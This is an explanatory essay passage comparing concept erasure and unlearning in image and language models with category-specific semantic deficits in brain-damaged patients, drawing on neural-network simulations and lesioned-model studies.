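A model that had lost the concept of vehicles should be unable to draw a bus. Saha and colleagues erased each of 11 class names in turn, then prompted for members of that class. In seven classes, including vehicles, animals and food, the members still appeared more than 80% of the time under every erasure method. For example, a model that no longer drew food when prompted with "food" would still draw a large pizza. The worst-affected classes were kitchen items and a mixed group of indoor objects, whose members appeared 57% to 66% of the time.

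Patients with semantic dementia show nearly the opposite pattern, since they keep "animal" longer than "crow". The most likely explanation is that these methods changed the model's response to the word "vehicle" but left most of its knowledge of vehicles intact. Lower in the hierarchy, a model that had lost "bird" also still drew a red bird.

For the reverse test, the researchers erased all 63 qualified versions of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and then asked the model for a couch with no qualifier. When they erased the versions all at once, the model still drew couches. Erasing them one after another was much better at stopping this, although with two methods the model still drew something couch-like. It is less clear whether a whole class survives the loss of its members. The study's appendix reports that it does, but the captions of the tables it cites describe the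 opposite test.

### A map of the damage

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how each of 25 concepts suffered when they erased any of the others. The concepts came in five groups of five: dog breeds, vehicles, wind instruments, buildings and equipment. The model drew 500 pictures of each, and a picture counted as correct if an image classifier had the right name among its five best guesses. If $G_0(j)$ is the share of correct pictures of concept $j$ from the original model and $G_e(j)$ is the share after erasing concept $e$, the damage is

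$$\Delta(e, j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j).$$

Most of the damage was local. Erasing the English springer, a kind of spaniel, eliminated it and sharply reduced the other four breeds, but most of the vehicles, buildings and other objects hardly changed. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts. This boundary looks sharper than the gradual fading found in language models, partly because a picture can get somewhat worse and still pass. Bui and colleagues detected weak effects further away when they used stricter measures.

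Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first. The earlier arithmetic has a similar asymmetry. Forgetting the robin changed the sparrow by 3/4, but forgetting the sparrow would change the robin by the full amount, because the robin has all three of the sparrow's properties.

Two concepts did not fit the local pattern. The model got worse at drawing the bell cote (a small structure that holds a church's bells) and the oboe whatever the researchers erased, even when the target was a spaniel or a pop star. Before any erasure, the model drew these two correctly only about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, trained on different data, the bell cote and the projector were the weak concepts, and these were the two that every erasure damaged. A concept's vulnerability therefore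 seems to depend on how well the model has learned it, not on the object itself.

Patients have similar trouble with unfamiliar things. A researcher who used the oboe as the only musical instrument in a test would wrongly conclude that erasing "spaniel" from a model damages its knowledge of instruments. To avoid this error, researchers should match test concepts on how well the original model draws them.

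Pass-or-fail scoring could explain part of this fragility. Suppose the quality of a concept's pictures follows a bell curve, and a picture passes if its quality is above some threshold. If 99% of the pictures pass, the average quality is 2.33 standard deviations above the threshold, while if 60% pass, it is only 0.25 above. If an erasure then lowers the quality of every picture by half a standard deviation, the pass rate falls to 97% for the first concept and 40% for the second, though quality dropped by the same amount in both. A patient's unfamiliar items might be more fragile for the same reason.

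The evidence for fragility is also thin because it comes from three concepts. Bui and colleagues erased all 25 concepts at once with ESD, a common method that retrains the model, and tested 50 unrelated concepts in ten groups. The original model drew insects worst, at 79%, yet they lost only 12 points, less than eight of the other nine groups did. An average over five insects might hide a very fragile one, but weakly learned concepts aren't always damaged most.

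### The choice of replacement

Collateral damage also depends on what replaces the erased concept. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for one target in each of the five groups. A synonym did the least damage but failed to erase the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A broader term, such as "dog" for the English springer, still harmed neighbours and sometimes made the erasure less complete. The best replacement in every group was a closely related concept, such as another spaniel for the springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

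For example, suppose the network's output for each thing is that thing's list of properties. Redirecting "robin" to a replacement then moves the sparrow's output by 3/4 of the difference between the replacement and the robin.

| Sparrow's output after redirecting "robin" to | Solid | Feathers | Eggs | Red | Yellow | Metal | For hitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any change) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
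| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The sparrow turns rather yellow when the canary is the replacement, but it still has feathers and lays eggs. It mostly stops being a bird with the other replacements.

Bui and colleagues built a method that searches during training for a suitable concept to replace the erased one. After they used it to erase five classes of object at once, the model still drew five other classes correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% before erasure and between 49.5% and 79.9% with five earlier methods. However, the method erased the target classes slightly less completely than most of its rivals did. A close relative is also not always an acceptable replacement, because an engineer who erases one weapon would not want the model to draw a similar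 one instead.

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) attribute much of the damage to methods that treat a target's identity and the visual structure it shares with its neighbours as a single signal. Their method chooses which direction to remove by using a small bank of concepts that should be kept. They report better preservation and competitive erasure for objects, styles and celebrities.

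### How much unrelated concepts suffer

The damage is not always local. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) erased ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time, and tested the other 12 after each erasure. After erasure with UCE, the model drew the others correctly 75% of the time, slightly below the unedited model's roughly 78% elsewhere in the study. Two versions of ESD scored 70% and 71%. Gradient ascent scored 52%, and STEREO, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the target back, scored 53%.

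Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept when the prompt names it from methods that make pictures of the concept less likely in general, such as gradient ascent. They tentatively suggest that the second kind does more harm to other concepts because it distorts the model's estimates of which pictures are likely. Some of their "unrelated" concepts were close relatives of the target, such as Picasso when the target was Van Gogh.

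In a larger comparison, *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle) and separated close concepts from distant ones. The table shows some of their results, with the last two columns given as percentages of the original model's performance.

| Method | Target absent when named | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
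|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours' performance, even though some were designed to protect other concepts. Unrelated concepts mostly survived, which supports the local pattern that Bui and colleagues found. This result is harder to reconcile with the heavy losses that Saha and colleagues found across all other objects, using some of the same methods. Their compound prompts may explain the difference, because a target such as "red car" shares a word with every other red thing on the list.

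### Overlap inside the model

Wang and colleagues argue that damage to neighbours is unavoidable when concepts overlap inside the model. They recorded the model's internal state for 50 prompts about each concept, halfway through drawing. They then estimated the overlap as

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{\text{number of target states within } \rho \text{ of a neighbour's state}}{\text{number of target states}},$$

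where $\rho$ is the median distance between two of the target's own states. The overlap was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. They also prove a lower bound on the damage,

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ limits how far the states of other concepts move on average, and $L$ limits how quickly the chance of an object appearing can change as the state moves. If $\kappa$ is above zero, erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect. The proof also needs an assumption about how often prompts for other things land in the overlap, because $\kappa$ measures only the target's side of it.

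STEREO's results follow the predicted order. It preserved 32% of the original performance on the castle's neighbours, 28% on the cat's, 15% on the horse's, 14% on the bear's and 2% on the dog's. But the dog's neighbours were "puppy", "labrador", "husky", "beagle" and "retriever", which are all dogs. By the standard of Saha and colleagues, a model that has lost dogs should lose labradors too, so much of this apparent damage is successful erasure. The castle's neighbours included palaces and cathedrals, which are not castles. Comparing the castle with the dog therefore confounds the effect of overlap with the effect of testing narrower terms instead of neighbours.

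Wang and colleagues added five more targets, with overlaps ranging from 0.37 for snakes to 0.83 for cars, so overlap no longer separated animals from manmade things. Averaged over four methods, preservation of neighbours fell steadily as overlap rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The overlap for castles was 0.27 in the original Stable Diffusion and 0.72 in a larger version, SDXL, so engineers would need to measure overlap again for each model.

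### Looks, meaning or company

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) grouped test concepts by their relation to the target to find out which neighbours are damaged. They discarded concepts that the original model drew badly, so their results exclude the cases most like the oboe. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the related concept, for the original model and after three of the five methods they tested.

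| Relation to the target | Original | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar (cat and tiger) | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Same narrow kind (goldfish and koi) | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Commonly paired (sun and moon) | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| Artists with similar styles | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |

Among objects, those in the same narrow category as the erased one were damaged most. Objects commonly paired with it were damaged about as much as those that look like it, or more. This might suggest that appearing together is enough to cause damage, although the paired sun and moon are also both bright discs in the sky, and the look-alike cat and tiger are also related in meaning.

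The neighbours in the map by Bui and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they were chosen from the names that a classifier most often confused with the target, and so were already look-alikes. A more useful test is their erasure of all 25 concepts at once, including five wind instruments and five dog breeds. Under ESD, the model's success with guitars, drums, cellos, organs and grand pianos fell from 99% to 33%, although none of these looks much like an oboe. Its success with chihuahuas, Tibetan mastiffs, foxes, wolves and hyenas fell only from 100% to 94%. Success with unrelated concepts fell by 19 points on average. Looks alone would predict more damage to foxes than to drums. The pattern is also the reverse of the usual one in HSVE, where animals are the weak category.

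Shared meaning could explain the damage to drums, but so could the fact that instruments appear together in orchestras. The model does link things that appear together. Wang and colleagues found that some models edited to erase horses still drew one when asked for a jockey at a racetrack. They did not report whether erasing horses damaged saddles or racetracks, which would test the effect of appearing together much more cleanly than the sun and the moon do.

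Other results suggest that the link between neighbouring concepts is visual. In FLUX, a newer image generator, the part that reads the prompt showed no measurable overlap between any of the five targets and their neighbours. ESD still cut performance on the neighbours of dogs, cats and castles to between 36% and 41%, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%. The entanglement must therefore be in the part that draws the image. Saha and colleagues also show cases where colour seems to be the link. After they erased "green broccoli", the model failed to draw a green handbag under every method they show. But erasing "large bed" also spoiled a red clock, which shares neither its colour nor its size, so single pictures are weak evidence.

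The experiments best support the view that damage spreads to other concepts through whatever they share with the target inside the model. Visual similarity probably accounts for much of the damage, and similarity in meaning seems to matter too. The evidence is weakest for damage caused by concepts merely appearing together. Wine glasses and drums were damaged while foxes were largely unaffected, which favours theories based on shared properties over theories that give each category its own circuit.

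The mix may also depend on how an engineer specifies the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods using reference pictures as well as words may suppress unrelated things with the same shape or pose. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), erasing one narrow concept can weaken others that are close to it in looks or meaning, even when the change is restricted to the part of the picture where the target appears.

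## Weakened and distorted representations

Shared properties help predict which knowledge is at risk, but the kind of damage may matter too. HSVE and semantic dementia both mainly damage the anterior temporal lobes, but the resulting semantic deficits differ. HSVE survivors make up nearly half of all published cases of a deficit for living things. Of 30 people with semantic dementia tested with proper controls, only one was worse on living things.

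Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, suggested that semantic dementia and HSVE disturb largely the same tissue in different ways, with semantic dementia weakening the signals that pass through it and HSVE distorting them. The damage also differs slightly in location, with HSVE affecting the inner side of the lobes more and semantic dementia the outer side. If this account is right, two unlearning methods that act on the same part of a model could leave it with different gaps and different kinds of wrong answers.

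### Patients matched on comprehension

The researchers compared seven HSVE survivors with seven people who had semantic dementia. They chose the second group to match the first in word comprehension, because a difference in category gaps might otherwise reflect only how ill each group was. On the comprehension test, in which patients heard a word and pointed to one of ten drawings, the HSVE group averaged 90% and the semantic dementia group 86%.

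Three naming tests followed. Two used pairs of living and manmade things matched for familiarity and word frequency, with 16 pairs in one test and 30 in the other. The third asked for specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird".

| Correct names | HSVE: animals | HSVE: artefacts | Semantic dementia: animals | Semantic dementia: artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 72% | 93% | 48% | 44% |
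| Longer list | 61% | 83% | 45% | 40% |
| Specific names | 28% | 34% | 26% | 27% |

On the longer list, six of the seven HSVE survivors were significantly worse at naming animals than artefacts. The seventh, S.S., named 66% of the animals and 56% of the artefacts.

The averages for semantic dementia on that list are less informative, because only four patients were tested on it and their scores varied widely. A.N. named every animal and 93% of the artefacts, M.A. named 57% of the animals and 23% of the artefacts, and E.K. named almost nothing. But none of the four was significantly worse on animals than on artefacts, and earlier studies had found the same in more than 20 other patients tested on the same list.

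The groups were matched on comprehension but differed in other ways. All but one of the HSVE survivors did badly on nonverbal puzzles that people with semantic dementia solved easily, and the survivors also had far worse memory for a complex drawing.

### Removing connections or adding noise

To test whether the kind of damage could explain the difference, Lambon Ralph and colleagues built a network with one layer of units for what things look like and another for their names and verbal facts. A third, "semantic" layer connected the two and stood for the anterior temporal lobes. Every semantic unit helped represent everything, unlike in Farah and McClelland's network.

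The network learned 30 living and 30 manmade things, each set divided into six groups of five closely similar items, like breeds of dog or makes of car. The groups of living things also had a lot in common with one another, as dogs and birds do, whereas the groups of manmade things had very little in common.

To simulate semantic dementia, the researchers removed random connections into, out of and within the semantic layer. To simulate HSVE, they kept those connections but added a random positive or negative number to the strength of each. For every patient, they found the amount of damage that gave the network the patient's comprehension score, then tested its naming without adjusting anything else. Removing connections impaired the naming of animals and artefacts equally, but adding noise impaired the naming of animals more, and the gap was about as large as in the patients.

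A single unit shows how the two kinds of damage differ. If $S$ is the total input a unit receives from other units, its activity is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-2)}}.$$

With no input, the unit's activity is only 0.12, so it has little effect on others. Suppose it has ten active inputs, seven of strength +1 and three of strength −1. Then $S$ is 4 and the activity is 0.88. If each connection has a 50% chance of removal, $S$ falls to 2 on average, which corresponds to an activity of 0.5. If all ten connections remain but each gets random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, $S$ still averages 4. In both cases, $S$ varies across damaged networks with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Removal therefore distorts the signal as much as this noise does, but also halves the signal's average strength.

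Whether distortion leads to a wrong name depends on how close the alternatives are, an effect known as crowding. Suppose that two things are a distance $d$ apart in the network's internal states, and that noise shifts a state along the line between them by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network takes one thing for the other if the shift carries the state past the halfway point, which happens with probability

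$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a given value. Let $\sigma$ be 1. If a dog and a fox are 2 units apart, the network confuses them 16% of the time. If a car and a boat are 4 apart, it confuses them only 2% of the time. But two breeds of dog and two makes of car might both be 1 apart, and then the rate is 31% for each. The same noise produces a large category gap with everyday names and no gap with specific ones.

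Crowding can help when signals are weak. Because animals are alike, even a faint signal from a picture of a fox will move the network towards the states that represent animals, where it may settle on "fox" or another animal's name. A faint signal from a picture of a boat may not bring the network close to any state it has learned, so no name becomes active enough to count as an answer. Removal thus caused about as many errors on animals as on artefacts, though for different reasons.

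### Testing the account on the patients

The researchers chose noise because they expected it to impair knowledge of animals more, so the fact that it reproduced the pattern seen in HSVE is weak evidence for the account. Three further predictions tested the account better.

One prediction was that patients should fail to name more things when signals are weak than when they are distorted, even when comprehension is equally good. The patients with semantic dementia did name far fewer things than the HSVE survivors (p = 0.004). However, severe trouble with naming was already a known feature of semantic dementia, so this result would have surprised few specialists.

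The account also predicts that the two kinds of damage will cause different naming errors. A patient with distorted signals should often call a fox a "dog", while one with weak signals should more often say "animal" or nothing. To compare errors at similar accuracy, the researchers took the four best namers with semantic dementia and the four worst with HSVE. As predicted, the HSVE patients more often gave the name of a similar thing, and the patients with semantic dementia more often failed to answer. This result matters most for unlearning, but it comes from eight people chosen from opposite ends of their groups.

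Finally, the category gap should vanish for specific names, because breeds of dog and makes of car are both crowded with similar items. The HSVE group's gap shrank from 22 points on the longer list to a non-significant 6 points on specific names. J.F., who had named 63% of the animals and 97% of the artefacts on the longer list, gave specific names for exactly half of each, so J.F.'s gap did not close merely because the test was so hard that scores bunched near zero. Still, with seven patients and 14 pictures in each category, the test could easily miss a modest gap.

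Lambon Ralph and colleagues conclude that these patients "do not really have a category-specific impairment at all" and instead have trouble telling similar things apart. This fits some of the earlier cases better than others. S.B.Y.'s definition of a wasp as a "bird that flies" looks like a confusion between similar things. J.B.R.'s "don't know" for "parrot" looks more like a weak signal, although he too had HSVE. Crowding does not explain J.J. either, who kept knowledge of animals but lost knowledge of almost everything else. Lambon Ralph and colleagues did not set out to explain such patients, but they suggest that damage further back in the brain may cut off knowledge of how to handle objects.

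They also considered whether HSVE might distort signals because it often damages the frontal lobes, which help people select the right meaning for the task at hand. They thought this unlikely because they had found no category gap in stroke patients who have trouble with this kind of selection. Relearning is a stronger alternative explanation, since all the HSVE survivors had left hospital at least 18 months before testing.

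### A replication that half worked

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated the simulation with two sets of 48 items, neither of which was the set used in 2007. One came with software released by a designer of the original network, and the researchers generated the other from a recipe published with an earlier version of that network. They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged them in four ways.

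The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference between artefact and animal naming, summed over all levels of damage. A positive number means the networks named artefacts better.

| Damage | Items from the software | Items from the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to connections | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removing connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
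| Removing semantic units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Weakening all connections equally | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The original result held with the software's items, but with the recipe's items, removing connections harmed artefacts more than animals, which does not happen in semantic dementia. Artefacts were also harmed more on average across twenty versions of the recipe's set, each with different random items.

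Guest and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how many properties each animal had. Animals averaged about 42 properties in the software's set and 36 in the recipe's, while artefacts averaged about 25 in both. When the researchers gave the recipe's animals more properties, the networks behaved as they had with the software's items. They conclude that removal affects both categories equally only if the effect of how many properties animals have cancels out the opposing effect of how similar they are to one another. If so, the even loss in semantic dementia depends on a balance that the theory does not explain.

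They also doubt that removing connections weakens signals at all, because nearly half of the connections in their networks were inhibitory, and removing an inhibitory connection makes the next unit more active. This objection seems too strong. In the earlier example, three of the ten connections were inhibitory, and removing half of the connections at random still halved the average input. A more serious problem is that weaker signals do not always cause an even loss. Weakening all connections equally, which reduces signals without adding randomness, favoured artefacts with one set of items and animals with the other.

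The effect of noise was more consistent. Noise harmed the animal items more with both sets, as crowding predicts, although the gap was several times larger with the software's items.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to kinds of error, Guest and colleagues damaged a network that had learned the sequences of actions for making tea and coffee. Adding noise, removing connections and removing units all led to the same mixture of skipped, misplaced and repeated steps. Only weakening all connections equally had a distinctive effect, making every error an omission. So weak signals can cause omissions, but removing parts of a network also distorts the remaining signals, and the resulting errors may look the same as those caused by noise.

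### The forecast for unlearning

By analogy, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal states should make the model confidently confuse the target with closely related concepts. Asked about a forgotten virus, it might describe a similar one. A method that removes components should more often produce no answer or a vague one, such as "a kind of germ". Both predictions are inferences from the patients, and Guest's results make the one about removal less certain than the one about scrambling.

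Crowding also implies that scrambling should harm a subject full of similar items, such as a family of viruses, more than one whose items differ widely, such as farm machinery. The difference should disappear when questions about both subjects require equally fine distinctions, such as those between strains of one virus or models of one type of tractor.

Common unlearning methods do not divide neatly into scrambling and removal. RMU comes closest to scrambling, but its effect differs from that of a little noise. A little noise leaves a state near its neighbours, so the model may pick one of them instead. RMU pushes the states for two related viruses towards the same random point, where neither name has an advantage, so one would expect nonsense rather than a neighbour's name. This fits the meaningless answers Ko and colleagues got from RMU models.

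Early in gradient ascent, the next most likely answer could replace the correct one, and it will often be a near neighbour. Later, the output can collapse into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suspect that NPO with a retain term leads to fluent answers with the wrong names. If it does, it may come closer to confident confusion than gradient ascent does.

When a model is trained to refuse, or to say "No idea" as in JensUn, its reply resembles a patient's failure to answer, but the reply is learned and so isn't evidence of a weak signal. Pruning, which deletes weights or whole components, is the only one of these methods that resembles removal in the simulations.

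None of the unlearning studies described here compares the errors from all four approaches after matching the models on accuracy. Without this matching, a difference in errors may mean only that one method did more damage. A fair test would stop each method at the same score on the forget set, then sort the wrong answers into near neighbours, broader terms, refusals, blanks and gibberish.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came close to such a comparison in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, though they were simulating aphasia, not unlearning. They damaged selected components of two language models by either setting the components' output to zero or replacing their weights with random numbers. But they graph test scores only for the models with random weights, and they do not report errors separately for the two kinds of damage.

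### Naming pictures after a stroke

Other researchers have deliberately damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. These studies test the basic assumption that a damaged language model fails as a damaged brain does. They don't directly test the theory of weak and distorted signals, because aphasia differs from both HSVE and semantic dementia.

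Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tested LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, on the 175 drawings of a standard naming test and kept the 158 it named correctly. They then added noise to one of its 40 language layers at a time, varying how many units they disturbed and how strongly, and repeated each of the 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds. A second program sorted the answers into the categories therapists use for patients.

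The noise changed each affected weight $w$ to $w(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. This is severe damage. Even at the mildest setting, $\varepsilon$ is below −1 about 18% of the time, which flips the weight's sign.

The damaged model made most of the kinds of error that patients make, and in similar proportions. It called peas "corn" and a pen "pencil", and for a tractor it once produced "sassd". But it seldom replaced a word with an unrelated one that sounds similar. Such errors made up at most 8% of answers for any one layer, compared with an average of 38% in the patients who mainly made such errors. This is probably because the model outputs written fragments of words and has no separate stage for assembling sounds.

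The researchers picked the best of 200,000 runs of the damaged model for each of 278 stroke survivors. For 97.8% of them, the model's error counts matched the patient's in at least six of the seven categories. When the researchers drew only five random settings, 35% of patients had a match that good. This fell only to 26% when they drew each category's count separately, so that the categories no longer varied together. The model therefore reproduces something about which errors occur together, but much of its success comes from the size of the search.

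A damaged model can also match a patient's error counts without failing on the same pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tested this with 88 patients, most of whom had taken the naming test many times. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that response and by how often the damaged model did, then correlated the two rankings. They also measured flatness, or how evenly the model spread its probability over possible words. Flatness is near 0 when one word has almost all the probability and 1 when all words are equally likely.

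| Response, with an example for "butterfly" | Correlation with patients | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Similar meaning ("moth") | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Similar meaning and sound ("dragonfly") | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Unrelated word ("table") | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Similar sound only ("buttercup") | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Invented word with a similar sound ("flitterfly") | 0.35 | 0.75 |
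| Other invented word | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Six of the eight correlations were significant, but not those for "buttercup" errors and unrelated invented words. The researchers had predicted that errors depending on sound would not match, though the earlier experiment had already suggested this for the "buttercup" errors.

The correlations are moderate. Both the patients and the model did poorly on stethoscopes and microscopes, perhaps partly because these are less familiar than most of the other objects. Before the damage, the model's successes hardly correlated with the patients' (0.13), so the damage made the model more like the patients. But if we exclude failures to respond, the patients' most common error for a picture never matched the model's. On hard pictures, patients tended to produce distorted or similar-sounding words, while the model tended to give no response or produce meaningless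 strings.

The flatness scores fit the theory's distinction between distorted and weak signals. When the damaged model produced "moth" for a butterfly, its probability was fairly concentrated on that word, as expected from a distorted signal. When it gave no response, its probability was spread over many words, as expected from a weak one.

However, the same kind of noise caused both, depending on where it was added. Noise in the earliest layers mostly led to no response, while noise in the middle and later layers led to more errors of meaning. Strong noise near the end produced many invented words. Adding noise therefore doesn't reliably cause confident confusion, and an unlearning method's errors may depend as much on which layers it changes as on whether it scrambles information or removes it. The researchers could also test crowding directly by comparing the model's scores on the test's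 animals and manmade objects.

### Removing parts of a language model

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero instead of adding noise, so their experiment is closer to pruning. They tested five small language models of about a billion weights each. In each run, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer, then asked the model to describe scenes, answer simple questions and repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked for symptoms of aphasia in the answers and in 6,000 samples of human speech, five sixths of them from people with aphasia.

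| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating the same words | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The damaged models almost never had trouble finding words or produced empty speech, though both should have been common if removal led to blanks and vague answers. One model did write "They are doing the thing now", which resembles the empty speech of some patients. Far more often, the models repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit.

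Part of this comes from having the models always choose the most probable next word, which encourages loops even in some undamaged models. When Roll and colleagues let one damaged model choose among likely words and penalised repetition, deleting the component they tested no longer produced loops. The shortage of vague speech is harder to dismiss, although a naming test might have revealed more trouble finding words.

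The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts rated by speech therapists, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human samples, compared with three pairs in the models. Fifty of the 306 human samples fitted a classic type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the types of aphasia reflect how the human brain is organised, and that not every damaged language system would produce them.

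Model size also matters. In a model with about seven billion weights, deleting components from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the researchers had to damage several layers at once to produce any. Light pruning of a large model might therefore cause no visible errors, and an engineer could infer little from that about the effects of pruning more.

Damaged models can still resemble patients when researchers search for the right damage. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled different combinations of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts guided the search. In 11 models, the search often found combinations that made the answer halting, as in Broca's aphasia, or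 fluent but senseless, as in Wernicke's aphasia. Removing heads was enough to produce either pattern, depending on which heads were removed, though the combinations for the two types shared about half of their heads.

The resemblance appeared only with the prompt used in the search. When the researchers gave the same damaged models other prompts, their language was still poor, but only 1 of 184 scored answers showed the intended type of aphasia.

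The researchers also left the heads intact and added a fixed direction, calculated from the difference between patients' and healthy people's transcripts, to the model's internal states. With this method, 67 of 153 answers to new prompts showed the intended type. RMU also moves internal states in a chosen direction, but here the direction has a meaning. The errors may therefore be more consistent across questions than those caused by removing parts of the model. Anyone classifying a model's errors after unlearning would need prompts that were not used to choose the method or its settings.

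## How retraining after damage shapes what is lost

The HSVE survivors tested by Lambon Ralph and colleagues had spent at least 18 months out of hospital seeing things, using them and hearing their names, so their scores reflect recovery as well as injury. In semantic dementia, the disease keeps destroying whatever the patient might regain. Uneven recovery might therefore explain the category gap after HSVE, whether or not the virus distorts signals.

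If so, HSVE survivors are a closer comparison for most unlearned models, because engineers usually train a model on a retain set while or soon after damaging the target. The comparison isn't exact, because a patient can try to relearn what he has forgotten about animals, whereas a retain set deliberately leaves out the target.

### The same damage with and without recovery

In *A unified model of human semantic knowledge and its disorders*, Chen, Lambon Ralph and Rogers (2017) built a network based on brain anatomy to separate the effects of recovery from those of injury. They pooled 49 brain-imaging papers to find regions that respond more to animals or more to manmade things, then scanned 24 people to trace the nerve fibres between these regions. The network's layers stood for the regions, and its connections followed the fibres. Four outer layers represented a thing's appearance, the words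 for it, how people handle it and what it is for. An inner layer stood for the anterior temporal lobe.

Fifteen copies of the network learned 24 animals and 24 tools. The animals were more alike than the tools, and only the tools had properties in the layers for handling and function. Training made the inner layers most closely connected to handling and function more active for tools, though these layers also helped represent animals. This happened even in networks trained without visual input, which matches brain scans of people blind from birth.

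This graded specialisation explains why the location of damage matters, without requiring a separate circuit for each category. When Chen and colleagues damaged the layers most involved in function, the network became somewhat worse at tools than animals. They compare this with 30 people who had tumours removed from a temporal lobe, and whose naming was 2 to 21 points worse for nonliving things than for living things. The network only partly explains J.J.'s impairment, because his gap was 71 points and he also lost fruit and vegetables, which the network never learned.

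To model semantic dementia, the researchers removed random connections into, out of and within the network's anterior temporal layer and tested naming straight away. To model HSVE, they did the same damage but retrained the network on all 48 items before testing. Without retraining, the networks named animals and tools about equally badly. With retraining they improved on both, but tools recovered further, especially after severe damage. The paper's supplement reports a very small disadvantage for animals even before retraining, so retraining widened an existing gap.

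Chen and colleagues give two reasons why tools recovered better than animals. The undamaged layers for handling and function supported new learning about tools but not about animals. The representations of animals were also close together in the damaged layer, so the network had trouble relearning to tell them apart.

In the simulation, the gap can also appear without retraining. Earlier scans had found more damage to nerve fibres in HSVE than in semantic dementia, especially towards the outer side of the temporal lobe. When Chen and colleagues added extra damage to the corresponding part of the network, the network was clearly worse at naming animals before any retraining, unless the damage was so severe that it could name almost nothing. They regard this explanation as compatible with the one based on retraining.

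They also retrained only the networks that stood for HSVE, though tumour surgery is a sudden injury too. And they balanced how often the names of animals and tools appeared in training, whereas someone recovering at home uses cups and scissors every day and may not see a zebra for years. Unequal practice could therefore produce part of the patients' gap between animals and tools. This possibility matters for unlearning because engineers choose what a model is retrained on.

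### Recovery time in the published cases

In the simulation, more retraining widened the gap between tools and animals after severe damage but narrowed it after mild damage, with or without the extra damage to the outer side. After severe damage, performance on tools kept improving while performance on animals lagged. After mild damage, the network presumably had enough connections left to tell the animals apart as well.

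Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the HSVE cases reviewed by Capitani and colleagues. For 19 of the 29 patients, they could work out the time between illness and first examination, which they used as a stand-in for relearning. They measured severity by each patient's average error rate on animals and artefacts. Among patients who failed more than half the items, those first examined over a year after the illness had larger gaps between the two categories than those examined sooner. Among milder patients, those examined later had smaller gaps. The interaction between time and severity was significant (p < 0.01), and 17 patients with other kinds of brain damage showed no such pattern.

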